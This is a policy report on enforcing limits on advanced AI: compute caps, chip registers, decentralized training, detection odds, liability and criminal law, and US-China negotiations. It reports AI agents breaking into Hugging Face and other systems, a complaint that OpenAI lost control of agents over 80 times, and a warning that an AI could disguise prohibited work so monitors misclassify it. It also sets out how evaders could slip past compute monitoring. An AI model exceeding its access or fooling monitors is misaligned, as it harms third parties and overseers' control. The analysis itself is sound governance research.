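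Developers might one day be able to release models that resist further training in dangerous skills, but they would have to show that this resistance survives a determined attacker with the weights and plenty of time. Until then, the most useful research would measure how dangerous existing models can become. Independent teams could train the strongest open-weight models further in hacking and research, using 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, and then test each version with the best available tools. If most of the gain came by 10²², MIRI's limit of 10²³ and its threshold for requiring permission would both be too high to prevent it. At $3 per H100-hour, the largest of these runs would cost under $100,000 if it reached the efficiency MIRI assumes, so a government could pay for the experiment long before negotiating a treaty.

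## Can hidden chips and scattered training be found?

Limits on training or running a model work only for chips that inspectors know about. An evader can keep chips off the register, or spread a prohibited run over many sites that each look too small to matter. How hard either is to detect depends mostly on the size of each site.

### From the factory to the register

Only a few companies handle an advanced AI chip before it reaches a data centre. Nvidia and a handful of others design the chips. TSMC makes most of them with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all the fast memory. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro put the chips into servers. Every step leaves sales records, so authorities could follow new chips from the factory. The millions of chips sold before any agreement are harder to trace because their owners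 may have moved or resold them.

An appendix to the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues describes how governments could find those older chips. Owners would declare every cluster above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and officials would compare the declarations with several years of sales records. Scher and colleagues expect this to help even against secret state projects, which probably bought their chips from an ordinary supplier at some point. Foreign inspectors could check samples of the records. Governments could also buy chips from owners who don't want to keep them at a monitored site, and buy broken ones so that nobody repairs them in secret.

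The methods that the appendix rates as very useful to a country's own authorities change with the size of the cluster:

| H100-equivalents | Most useful methods |
|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | Declarations, sales records, inspections, satellites, interviews |
| 1,000 | Declarations, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | Declarations, inspections, interviews, purchase programmes, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
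| 16 | Declarations, purchase programmes, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| 1 | None; authorities never register single chips |

Large data centres have substations, transmission lines and waste heat that satellites can see. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants use similar amounts of power, so inspectors could visit every one to check that it isn't a disguised data centre. But an H100 chip draws only 700 watts, so 16 of them use about 11 kilowatts, which is easy to miss in any office building. Authorities would depend almost entirely on honest owners, informants and undercover police to find a site that small.

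### Checking what registered chips do

Inspectors also need to know what the registered chips are used for. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only MIRI's draft would gather chips into monitored facilities. *A Narrow Path* provides for on-site inspectors but not tamper-proof cameras or devices that check a chip's activity.

The simplest methods are the most mature. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates physical inspections as established and video tours directed by an auditor as relatively established. It calls location checks based on a chip's response time novel. It also suggests using export enforcement to test such methods before an international agreement relies on them. This seems sensible, because a failure in export enforcement would do much less harm than a failure under an agreement.

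Another approach is to monitor a cluster from outside, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) builds on proposals for a "digital perimeter", equipment that commits the owner to a record of all the data that enters or leaves the cluster. Inspectors could later check the owner's account against the record.

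*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds that methods for proving which data went into a model need more research before anyone can use them. It also warns that users, or the AI itself, could disguise prohibited work so that a monitor classifies it as permitted.

| Method | What it can show | State by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Which chips are at a site | Established |
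| Video tour | The same, from a distance | Relatively established |
| Satellite and power data | Where large sites are | Usable, but misses small sites |
| Response-time check | Roughly where a chip is | Novel |
| Network recording | What entered and left a cluster | Research designs |
| On-chip metering | How much a chip has computed | Not ready for enforcement |
| Proof of training data | What a model learned from | Needs more research |

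On-chip meters and proofs of training can't reveal a chip that its owner never declared. Current chips have no tracking firmware, as Scher and colleagues point out, and owners can refuse the update that would add it. Scher's team suggests bundling the update with security patches, which might work on individuals but not on a government.

### How distant sites train one model

In ordinary training, groups of chips process different data and exchange their corrections to the weights after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years over home internet connections that upload at 60 megabits per second.

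DiLoCo, a method published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains alone for a number of steps, which can be as high as 500.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones and sends the difference.
4. The sites combine the differences, update the old weights, and repeat the process from there.

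In the simplest version, the update is

new weights = old weights − α × average difference

where α sets the size of the step. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites send 500 times less data and lose only a little quality.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, added compression that made the messages 146 times smaller. Each site sent only 64 of every 4,096 differences, rounded to two bits, and kept the rest to add to later messages. About 20 participants trained the model at a time, each with at least eight B200 chips. Anyone could join without permission, and software scored contributions partly by how much they improved the model's predictions. After every 20 minutes of computing, the exchange took 70 seconds, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time.

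The connection speeds in the paper don't fit that figure. Each message was about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 20 of them at the stated limit of 500 megabits per second would take over ten minutes. The limit may have applied to each chip instead of each participant. If it applied to each participant, the chips could have computed only about 60% of the time, which would still be enough to train a model this way.

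The table lists the main public training runs done over the internet. The compute figures are 6 × parameters × tokens. Random guessing on the MMLU exam would score about 25%.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Time spent computing | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 82% | 32.7 |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Not given | 24.2 |
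| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 94.5% | 67.1 |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 82% | Not given |

Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, was the first model from scattered training to match an ordinary model of its size. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6 on the same test after training on nearly twice as much text. Clark writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024. Covenant-72B is well behind the frontier, but its training used almost half the computation at which MIRI's draft prohibits training. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans for a much larger run on the same network.

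Orion-100B instead split the model itself, so that each participant needed only one chip. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that 48 older A100 chips in five American data centres trained at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. The developers stopped after two days because of the cost, and at that pace they would have needed about eight years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The run shows that participants can be much smaller than the smallest cluster MIRI would register, but it was too short and slow to show that such a network can finish training a large model.

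Large companies can also combine distant data centres, which could let them get around *A Narrow Path*'s limit on the size of each one. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites about 1,000 kilometres apart at over 96% of the speed of a single site, although Miotti thought slow connections would make this inefficient. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that lets sites train without waiting for each other. A central program combines the updates from whichever sites have sent them, so training continues if one fails. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips and frequent failures, eight independent groups did useful work 80% of the time, compared with 40% for a single group. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. Sites like these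 would be visible to satellites, so inspectors would mainly have to add up their computation.

### How far can it scale?

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used for training over the internet has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while that used for frontier training has grown about fivefold a year. In December 2025, the largest internet runs used roughly a thousand times less computation than the largest frontier models. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the networks running them can gather enough chips this decade.

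Its comparisons suggest how far they might get. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. In 100 days, a network of that speed could perform

2.4 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A network with about $30 billion invested in it, as much as Bitcoin's, might train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI thinks the largest networks of 2025 could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, and that bandwidth is unlikely to limit this growth soon.

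The frontier may be closer than Epoch AI assumed. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took under 10²⁶ FLOP, about 200 times what Covenant-72B used. Scattered training would reach that level in less than two years if it kept growing twentyfold a year, but that rate was measured from tiny early projects and is unlikely to last.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because many computers can make practice attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 computers to refine a model with 32 billion parameters.

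### How many small sites would an evader need?

Suppose an evader wants to match a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in a single place, and uses sites of 16 H100s to stay below the registration limit. MIRI's draft also prohibits certain methods of distributed training, so the project would be illegal, but inspectors would still have to find it. MIRI estimates that one site would need 731 days to train such a model.

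More sites also waste more computation. Eight sites need about 1.5 times as much as one for the same quality, and Epoch AI's rough extrapolation to 10,000 sites is six times. A curve through both figures gives, for S sites,

days ≈ 731 × S^0.195 ÷ S

MIRI deliberately assumes very fast chips, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each H100. The batch sizes in *Covenant-72B* imply that its chips ran at about a quarter of their 16-bit rating, even while they were computing. At that efficiency everything takes about four times as long:

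| Sites | H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's chip speed | 10²⁴ FLOP, Covenant-72B's efficiency | 10²⁶ FLOP, Covenant-72B's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2 years | 8 years | 800 years |
| 20 | 320 | 66 days | 9 months | 72 years |
| 100 | 1,600 | 18 days | 72 days | 20 years |
| 1,000 | 16,000 | 3 days | 11 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 160,000 | 11 hours | 2 days | 6 months |

These figures assume that no site fails, connections are good enough and algorithms don't improve. At 2025 prices, the chips would cost about $10 million for 20 sites, which a wealthy individual could afford, and $500 million for 1,000 sites. The limit of 16 chips therefore doesn't prevent a run of 10²⁴ FLOP unless authorities can also find a few hundred missing chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take tens of thousands of chips or many years.

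Low caps are therefore the hardest to enforce. A small company could exceed MIRI's cap, while exceeding Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ would take a huge hidden stock of chips. But a high cap would have to fall towards MIRI's level as algorithms improve.

### Smuggled, Chinese and consumer chips

A few hundred chips is a tiny share of those already unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for more than 6,000 sites with 16 chips each. The tenfold range reflects how little outsiders know about where the chips are. If China supported an agreement, many of the current owners might register their chips, since most probably bought them for ordinary commercial work. But the smuggled chips would be an obvious source for a state that wanted a secret reserve.

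Chinese production leaves a gap in the sales records. American officials can demand records from Nvidia, but they would need China's cooperation to get records for chips designed by Huawei, and that is more a political question than a technical one. Inspectors at the factories could count new chips but would have to rely on Chinese records for those already sold.

The world's stock of AI chips is so large that missing even a small share would leave many hidden. Epoch AI put the stock at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, counting only Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. If authorities found 98.5% of them, as Plan A expects, about 235,000 would remain hidden. The stock has grown since, and each year without tracking adds more chips that authorities will have to find later.

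No register could cover consumer hardware. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that Folding@home had 280,000 graphics processors at its peak, and Orion-100B's developers plan to add gaming cards and Apple computers to their network. But Folding@home advertised for volunteers, and Covenant-72B coordinated its participants through a public blockchain. A prohibited project couldn't recruit that openly without the police noticing. It could hijack other people's computers instead, but their owners and security companies would be looking for it.

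### Easy to evade, or slow and risky?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* credits the strongest sceptical case to Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance. Mueller argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of the world's distributed computers, which is unrealistic at best. The paper adds that an evader could split a training run among several cloud companies to keep each part below the reporting threshold, much as money launderers split up deposits. It also warns that frontier runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling.

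Defenders of compute limits can reply that a ban works if evasion is so slow and risky that few people try it. A prohibited project needs staff, chips and money for months, and its sites have to exchange updates with one another. If inspectors find one site, they have a good chance of tracing the rest.

Suppose inspectors have a probability p of finding any given site in a month, and that one discovery ends the project. Then

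chance of escaping = (1 − p)^(sites × months)

Adding sites shortens the run but gives inspectors more places to find, and the two effects nearly cancel. At Covenant-72B's efficiency, a run equivalent to 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 170 site-months with 20 sites and 370 with 1,000. If p, the chance that inspectors find a given site in a given month, is 1%, the 20-site project escapes detection about 18% of the time and the 1,000-site project about 2%. If p is 0.1%, they escape 84% and 69% of the time. MIRI's faster chips would cut the site-months to a quarter, so even with p at 1%, the 20-site project would escape about two-thirds of the time.

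A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes a hundred times as many site-months as one near MIRI's limit. If it were spread over 1,000 sites, even a 0.01% monthly chance of detecting each site would catch it about 97% of the time. Mueller's objection is therefore much weaker for frontier-sized runs. But if algorithms improve sixfold a year, after two years a model with the same abilities would take only about 1,000 site-months to train. A monthly detection rate of 0.1% per site, which would have caught almost every such project at first, would then miss more than a third of them.

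The disagreement therefore depends on p, which governments could measure. A team in a cooperating country could hide 50 clusters of 16 chips in ordinary buildings and run them for ten months while inspectors searched for them using the powers in MIRI's draft. In those 500 site-months, inspectors would be expected to find about five clusters if p is 1%, and probably one or none if it is 0.1%. The inspectors should separately record how often finding one cluster leads them to another. The chips would cost about $25 million and could return to normal use afterwards. If inspectors found almost nothing, negotiators would have to reduce the world's stock of chips or accept that small groups could exceed a cap as low as MIRI's.

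## Liability and prison terms for developers

Inspectors can't watch everyone, so the plans also use the threat of legal action to deter developers. Aguirre relies mainly on lawsuits, and ControlAI's British draft relies on criminal trials.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and does $10 million of damage. One company developed the model, and a much smaller one was running it. Under fault-based liability, the hospital has to show a company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it only has to show the agent caused the damage, however careful the companies were. If the two companies are jointly and severally liable, the hospital can collect the full $10 million from either, so it can still recover the full amount if the smaller one is bankrupt. An executive who is personally liable may have to pay too, and could go to prison if the liability is criminal.

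### Abnormally dangerous AI

American courts already apply strict liability to activities that stay dangerous even when everyone is careful. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, cites blasting with dynamite and handling nuclear waste as examples. An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* would extend strict liability to training and running AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable. Liability would be joint and several for any harm the model causes. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. The law would also specify when a court may stop a company from developing a high-risk system before any harm has occurred.

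Developers of systems that are small, weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed safe can claim exemptions, or safe harbours, from strict liability, but they are still liable for carelessness. The exemption for small systems requires only credible estimates of computation, while the others require a safety case that an agency or accredited auditor has approved. Any one of the five seems to be enough, which is risky because a program that only designs viruses is narrow, so its developer could escape strict liability.

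The main argument for strict liability is that nobody has established what careful AI development looks like. Porcaro points out that in a negligence case, a judge or jury might have to work it out from cutting-edge research. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. Under a negligence rule, a company that had taken reasonable care would owe nothing to the people its AI harmed.

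Courts could extend the existing doctrine without a new law, but Porcaro concedes that they have traditionally reserved it for risks of physical harm, not data theft or financial loss. The doctrine also usually excludes activities in common use, and businesses everywhere now use AI agents. State legislatures could remove both obstacles. English judges are more reluctant to impose strict liability, though *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) finds that they sometimes stretch the duty of care so far that the result is much the same as strict liability.

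Under strict liability, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove fault but must still prove what caused the harm. OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, even though it had the records. If strangers had modified an open-weight model and used it for the attack, Hugging Face might never have learned whom to sue. Aguirre's scheme therefore depends on companies keeping complete logs of what their agents do, which is feasible now, and on investigators being able to trace an attack to a particular model, which is much harder once people have copied and modified it.

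According to *The AI Liability Puzzle*, foreseeability is as central to strict liability as to negligence. In an American case from 1954, the noise of blasting frightened mink into killing their young, and the court refused to apply strict liability because that isn't the kind of harm that makes blasting dangerous. Someone harmed by an AI failure that nobody had imagined might lose in court for the same reason. Aguirre's wording, which covers "any harms", would probably prevent this if a legislature adopted it.

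### What the British draft would punish

ControlAI's draft doesn't require any harm. Its main offences are these:

| Conduct | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Developing superintelligence, or helping to | Intent, or reckless disregard of the risk | Life in prison; for a company, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Deploying or operating it | Intent | The same |
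| Working towards automated AI research | Intent | The same |
| Ignoring the prescribed precautions | No reasonable excuse | A fine that the Home Secretary sets |
| Giving false information or destroying records | Intent to conceal | Two years in prison, a fine or both |

The third offence would affect today's companies most. An engineer who builds a system for automating AI research could in principle get a life sentence even if the system never leads to superintelligence.

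The fines are large but might not stop a determined company. With a worldwide turnover of £20 billion, it could owe up to £2 billion. If it carried on, the court could add up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day:

0.05 × £20 billion ÷ 365 ≈ £2.7 million a day

A company that expected superintelligence to earn trillions might be willing to pay that for years. It would have more to fear from the forfeiture clause. After a conviction, the court must confiscate the relevant model weights, data, code and hardware, and have them destroyed unless investigators need them.

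The most contentious part is the definition of reckless disregard. It requires a substantial risk that the work could develop superintelligence or help someone else to. The defendant must also have failed to consider that risk properly, or gone ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so. English criminal law normally requires that the defendant was aware of the risk. Under the draft, a researcher who never thought about it could go to prison for life. This is harsh, but the usual test would give developers a reason to avoid looking for risks.

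Breaking the government's rules on precautions is enough to prove recklessness if the breach is connected with the risk and there is no evidence to the contrary. The court must also consider whether the risk was foreseeable, whether the developer ignored warnings, and any extra precautions the developer took. But the court gives no credit for precautions meant to manage a superintelligence rather than prevent one, so an improved off switch wouldn't help the defence. A person charged with intentional development can't rely on having meant to do good or having followed a voluntary industry code.

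Anyone who is partly responsible for a company's offence, or who takes part in it, counts as having committed it too. To avoid conviction, the person must show that they didn't intend to take part in anything that might be an offence, couldn't reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to make sure they weren't. A junior engineer who suspected the truth and stayed to argue for better safeguards would fail the second condition. The judge could consider the engineer's junior position and efforts to reduce the risk only when sentencing.

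The draft tries to keep these threats from silencing people. Developers who report an accident would get protection if they had taken prescribed measures to avoid one. Someone who informs on others before coming under investigation would face reduced liability. Whistleblowers would have anonymous channels, and retaliating against them would be a crime. They would also be immune from prosecution if they acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent the breach, but only "under this Part", which covers enforcement. The offences of developing superintelligence and automating AI research are in earlier parts. Read literally, the draft would therefore give whistleblowers immunity for obstructing an inspector but not for helping to build the system they report. The clause that sets the fine for ignoring precautions also cites the wrong subsection, which a defence lawyer would notice.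 Both errors are easy to correct.

Existing criminal law fits autonomous agents poorly. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that hacking law assumes a person intended the break-in. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack on Hugging Face. The British draft avoids this problem by judging the developer's decisions instead of the agent's. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) discusses going further, with offences that would require neither intent nor negligence when a developer's agents create systemic risks to society. It compares them to the strict rules for chemical companies that pollute waterways. The argument for such offences is that developers would protect the public more actively. But researchers are already trying to do this, and people can still get around models' safeguards after more than twenty years of such research. The threat of prison can't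 make developers meet a standard that nobody knows how to meet, though it might make them stop development.

### When the harm exceeds the company's value

Lawsuits work badly for the disasters that worry the plans' authors most. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, and the company behind it is worth $500 billion:

expected harm = 0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion

company's expected loss = 0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion

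A company can't lose more than it has, so if its assets cover only 5% of the harm it might cause, it has no financial reason to care about the other 95%. Suppose a $10 billion safety programme would halve the risk and so prevent $50 billion in expected harm. The public should want the programme, but it would save the company only $2.5 billion, less than it costs. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* concludes that direct liability is ineffective against risks too large to insure. Liability also couldn't be enforced after human extinction, because there would be no courts and nobody to sue.

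Joint and several liability helps a little. If a cloud provider worth $3 trillion were also liable, the two companies' combined expected loss would be up to $35 billion. That is still only about a third of the expected harm, but the provider would have a strong reason to find out what its customer was doing.

**Compulsory insurance.** *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes copying the rules for nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a cap well above what they could pay themselves. They would have to carry insurance, so insurers with their own money at stake would want to check their safety. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer. This would reduce litigation and let insurers offer more cover, but the cloud provider would lose its reason to be careful. Aguirre instead proposes joint and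 several liability, which would let victims claim the full amount from any liable party.

Insurers may not want to cover AI risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reported that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI perils seen so far. Nine months later, Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposed four government measures to build up the market. Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but AI catastrophes have no claims history. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, $100 billion of cover should cost about $100 million a year. If the risk is 5%, it should cost $5 billion. Nobody yet knows which figure is closer, so compulsory insurance needs the same science of risk as the top safety tier in *Keep the Future Human*. If insurers refused to sell cover at any price, compulsory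 insurance would amount to a ban, which some advocates would welcome.

**Punitive damages for near misses.** The law professor Gabriel Weil would make companies pay for the risks they create as well as the harm they do, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*. When a minor accident could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add the cost of that risk to the bill while the company could still pay. Suppose the project above also has a 50% chance of a minor accident first. To make the company face the full $100 billion in advance, the court would have to charge

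$100 billion ÷ 0.5 = $200 billion

for the accident. If the chance of a minor accident were only 10%, the charge would be $1 trillion, twice what the company is worth. With these numbers, the method works only if a warning is at least 20% likely. It can't deal with a system that behaves well until it causes a disaster, which is what MIRI's founders fear.

American courts would also resist such awards. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the actual damages would rarely be constitutional, although it has allowed courts to consider harm that nearly happened. A $200 billion award for a $10 million accident would be 20,000 times the damage. Judges would need believable estimates of how close each accident came to catastrophe, and companies would have a strong motive to hide accidents. Someone would also have to sue. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches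 a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive said there should be a way to hold companies accountable for such attacks, but that his own company wouldn't take legal action for now.

No executive could pay for a catastrophe, but the threat of prison doesn't depend on wealth, and the British offences apply before a disaster instead of after it. For the largest risks, this makes criminal law a better deterrent than damages. It could also drive away cautious staff, who are probably the most likely to worry about prosecution and whom a company most needs to notice danger. Florida has already named an executive in a civil case. In June 2026 it sued Sam Altman and five OpenAI entities on grounds including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*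 (2026). That case is about ChatGPT's effects on its users, so it won't show how courts treat the people responsible for an agent that escapes.

### What California's suit may test

Liability is the part of Aguirre's plan closest to current American policy. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which favours private governance, calls liability the country's default way of governing frontier AI, though the rules vary considerably from state to state. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, the White House wants lawsuits rather than new regulations to keep AI safe, but experts say that US law may not cover rogue agents. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues that the law needs changing. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part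 II)* compares liability's advocates to well-meaning earlier reformers, but concedes that individuals and small businesses without technical expertise can hardly be expected to bear every risk of the AI they use.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, without proper oversight, and that it admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a challenge that every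 major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic and Meta have said that their systems also hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

One of the state's two legal theories is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the rights of the public. California courts have used it to make paint manufacturers pay to deal with lead in old houses. The case could show whether dangerous AI testing counts as a public nuisance even when it has done only modest damage. If it does, states could act without waiting for a catastrophe or for a victim willing to sue.

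The other theory, unfair competition, is less promising as a deterrent. California's statute allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so 80 losses of control would cost OpenAI up to $200,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted every user OpenAI had misled.

The suit won't directly test strict liability, because California argues that OpenAI was careless. In its complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. If the state proves its case, ordinary fault-based law may be enough for incidents like this one. OpenAI's reply could help it in this suit, since a company looks less careless when it follows the practice of its whole industry. Under Aguirre's rules, the same reply could help the plaintiff, because work whose dangers no laboratory can prevent fits the legal definition of an abnormally dangerous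 activity.

If California wins, the judge will have to decide which safeguards would make such tests acceptable. The obvious first steps are better monitoring and stronger isolation, which the court could order without new research. Specifying how to contain the next, more capable model would be much harder, because the experts the judge would have to rely on don't yet know how to do it.

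## Would rival states join, comply and stay?

Nobody can order the United States or China to give up superintelligence, so both governments would have to choose a ban and keep choosing it. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that all governments should be able to agree, because none has an interest in a technology that no one can control. His conclusion follows only if they all believe no one could control superintelligence. A government that expects to stay in control might see a chance at a permanent lead over its rivals.

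### A game with two states

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, examines this choice in a 2026 essay on "capability restraint", or deliberate limits on AI development. In his example, a state sees a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%.

Suppose the state scores a world under its own leadership at 100, a shared order at 70, a world under its rival at 40 and extinction at 0. Joint restraint is then worth 0.9 × 70 = 63. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table adds two states with other beliefs:

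| State | Risk if it builds first / if its rival does | Both restrain | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race | Trust it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried (Carlsmith's example) | 50% / 60% | 63 | 50 | 16 | 33 | 57% |
| Expects disaster | 95% / 95% | 63 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 3% |
| Confident | 5% / 60% | 63 | 95 | 16 | 55.5 | No amount is enough |

The worried state gains nothing by breaking a pact that its rival keeps, but it is better off racing if its rival races. Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, in which hunters do best by cooperating, but each must trust the others to turn up. The confident state gains by racing whatever its rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

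"Trust" here is the probability q that the rival will hold back. For the worried state, restraint is the better choice if

63q + 16(1 − q) > 50q + 33(1 − q), so q > 17/30 ≈ 57%

The state that expects disaster needs very little trust in its rival, because it loses almost nothing if the rival cheats. If it also thinks that two competing projects would raise the risk to 98%, joining the race is worth 1.4 and staying out is worth 2, so it should stay out even if its rival doesn't. Two such states could keep a ban with hardly any inspectors.

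### Why evidence matters more than drafting

A well-drafted treaty can change these numbers, but not by enough to restrain the confident state, which gains 95 − 63 = 32 points by breaking the pact. If inspectors had a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty would have to be 64 points, more than the difference between leading the world and living under its rival. Sharing the benefits of AI helps restrain less confident states. If it raised the value of a shared order from 70 to 90, a state would hold back once it believed the risk was 19%, instead of 37%, though the confident state would still race.

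Evidence that superintelligence is dangerous changes the belief that makes racing attractive. Both governments have to accept it, because one confident state is enough to start a race, and each has to know that the other accepts it. Beijing could see a warning from an American company as a trick to keep China behind. Browne recalls that before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and found it extremely unlikely. Nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

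A UN scientific panel has begun to supply evidence that doesn't come from either rival. Its September brief on the Hugging Face attack warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm, according to *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026). A government that takes "slight" to mean a few percent would behave like the confident state. Advocates can answer that the panel was studying existing AI agents and that the risk from superintelligence is much greater, but they would need evidence for that second claim.

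American and Chinese scientists could run the same experiments on models from both countries, for instance to test whether safety training still works as models become more capable. The results might show less danger than the advocates expect, so sceptics also have a reason to support the work.

### Where governments stood in December 2026

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States totally rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports. He compared people who warn that AI will kill everyone to those who warn about climate change.

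President Xi arrived in Washington the next day. The two sides agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree*), but they signed no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The two governments' accounts are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Trump has adopted "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so American negotiators would need another word for the systems a treaty would ban.

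In early November, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump opposed global rules and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work. Public statements also don't specify who will staff the incident channel or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

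Competition continued alongside these talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Chinese officials write about the danger more openly. In November, the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. This is encouraging for advocates of a prohibition, but a country that is behind also gains when the leader slows down, so it is hard to know whether China would take the same view if it were ahead.

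Other governments have gone further than either rival. On 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. The signatories include the prime minister of the Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML. The United States, China and Britain did not sign, and the text doesn't mention a ban. In November, governments and companies meeting in Paris pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings of serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026).

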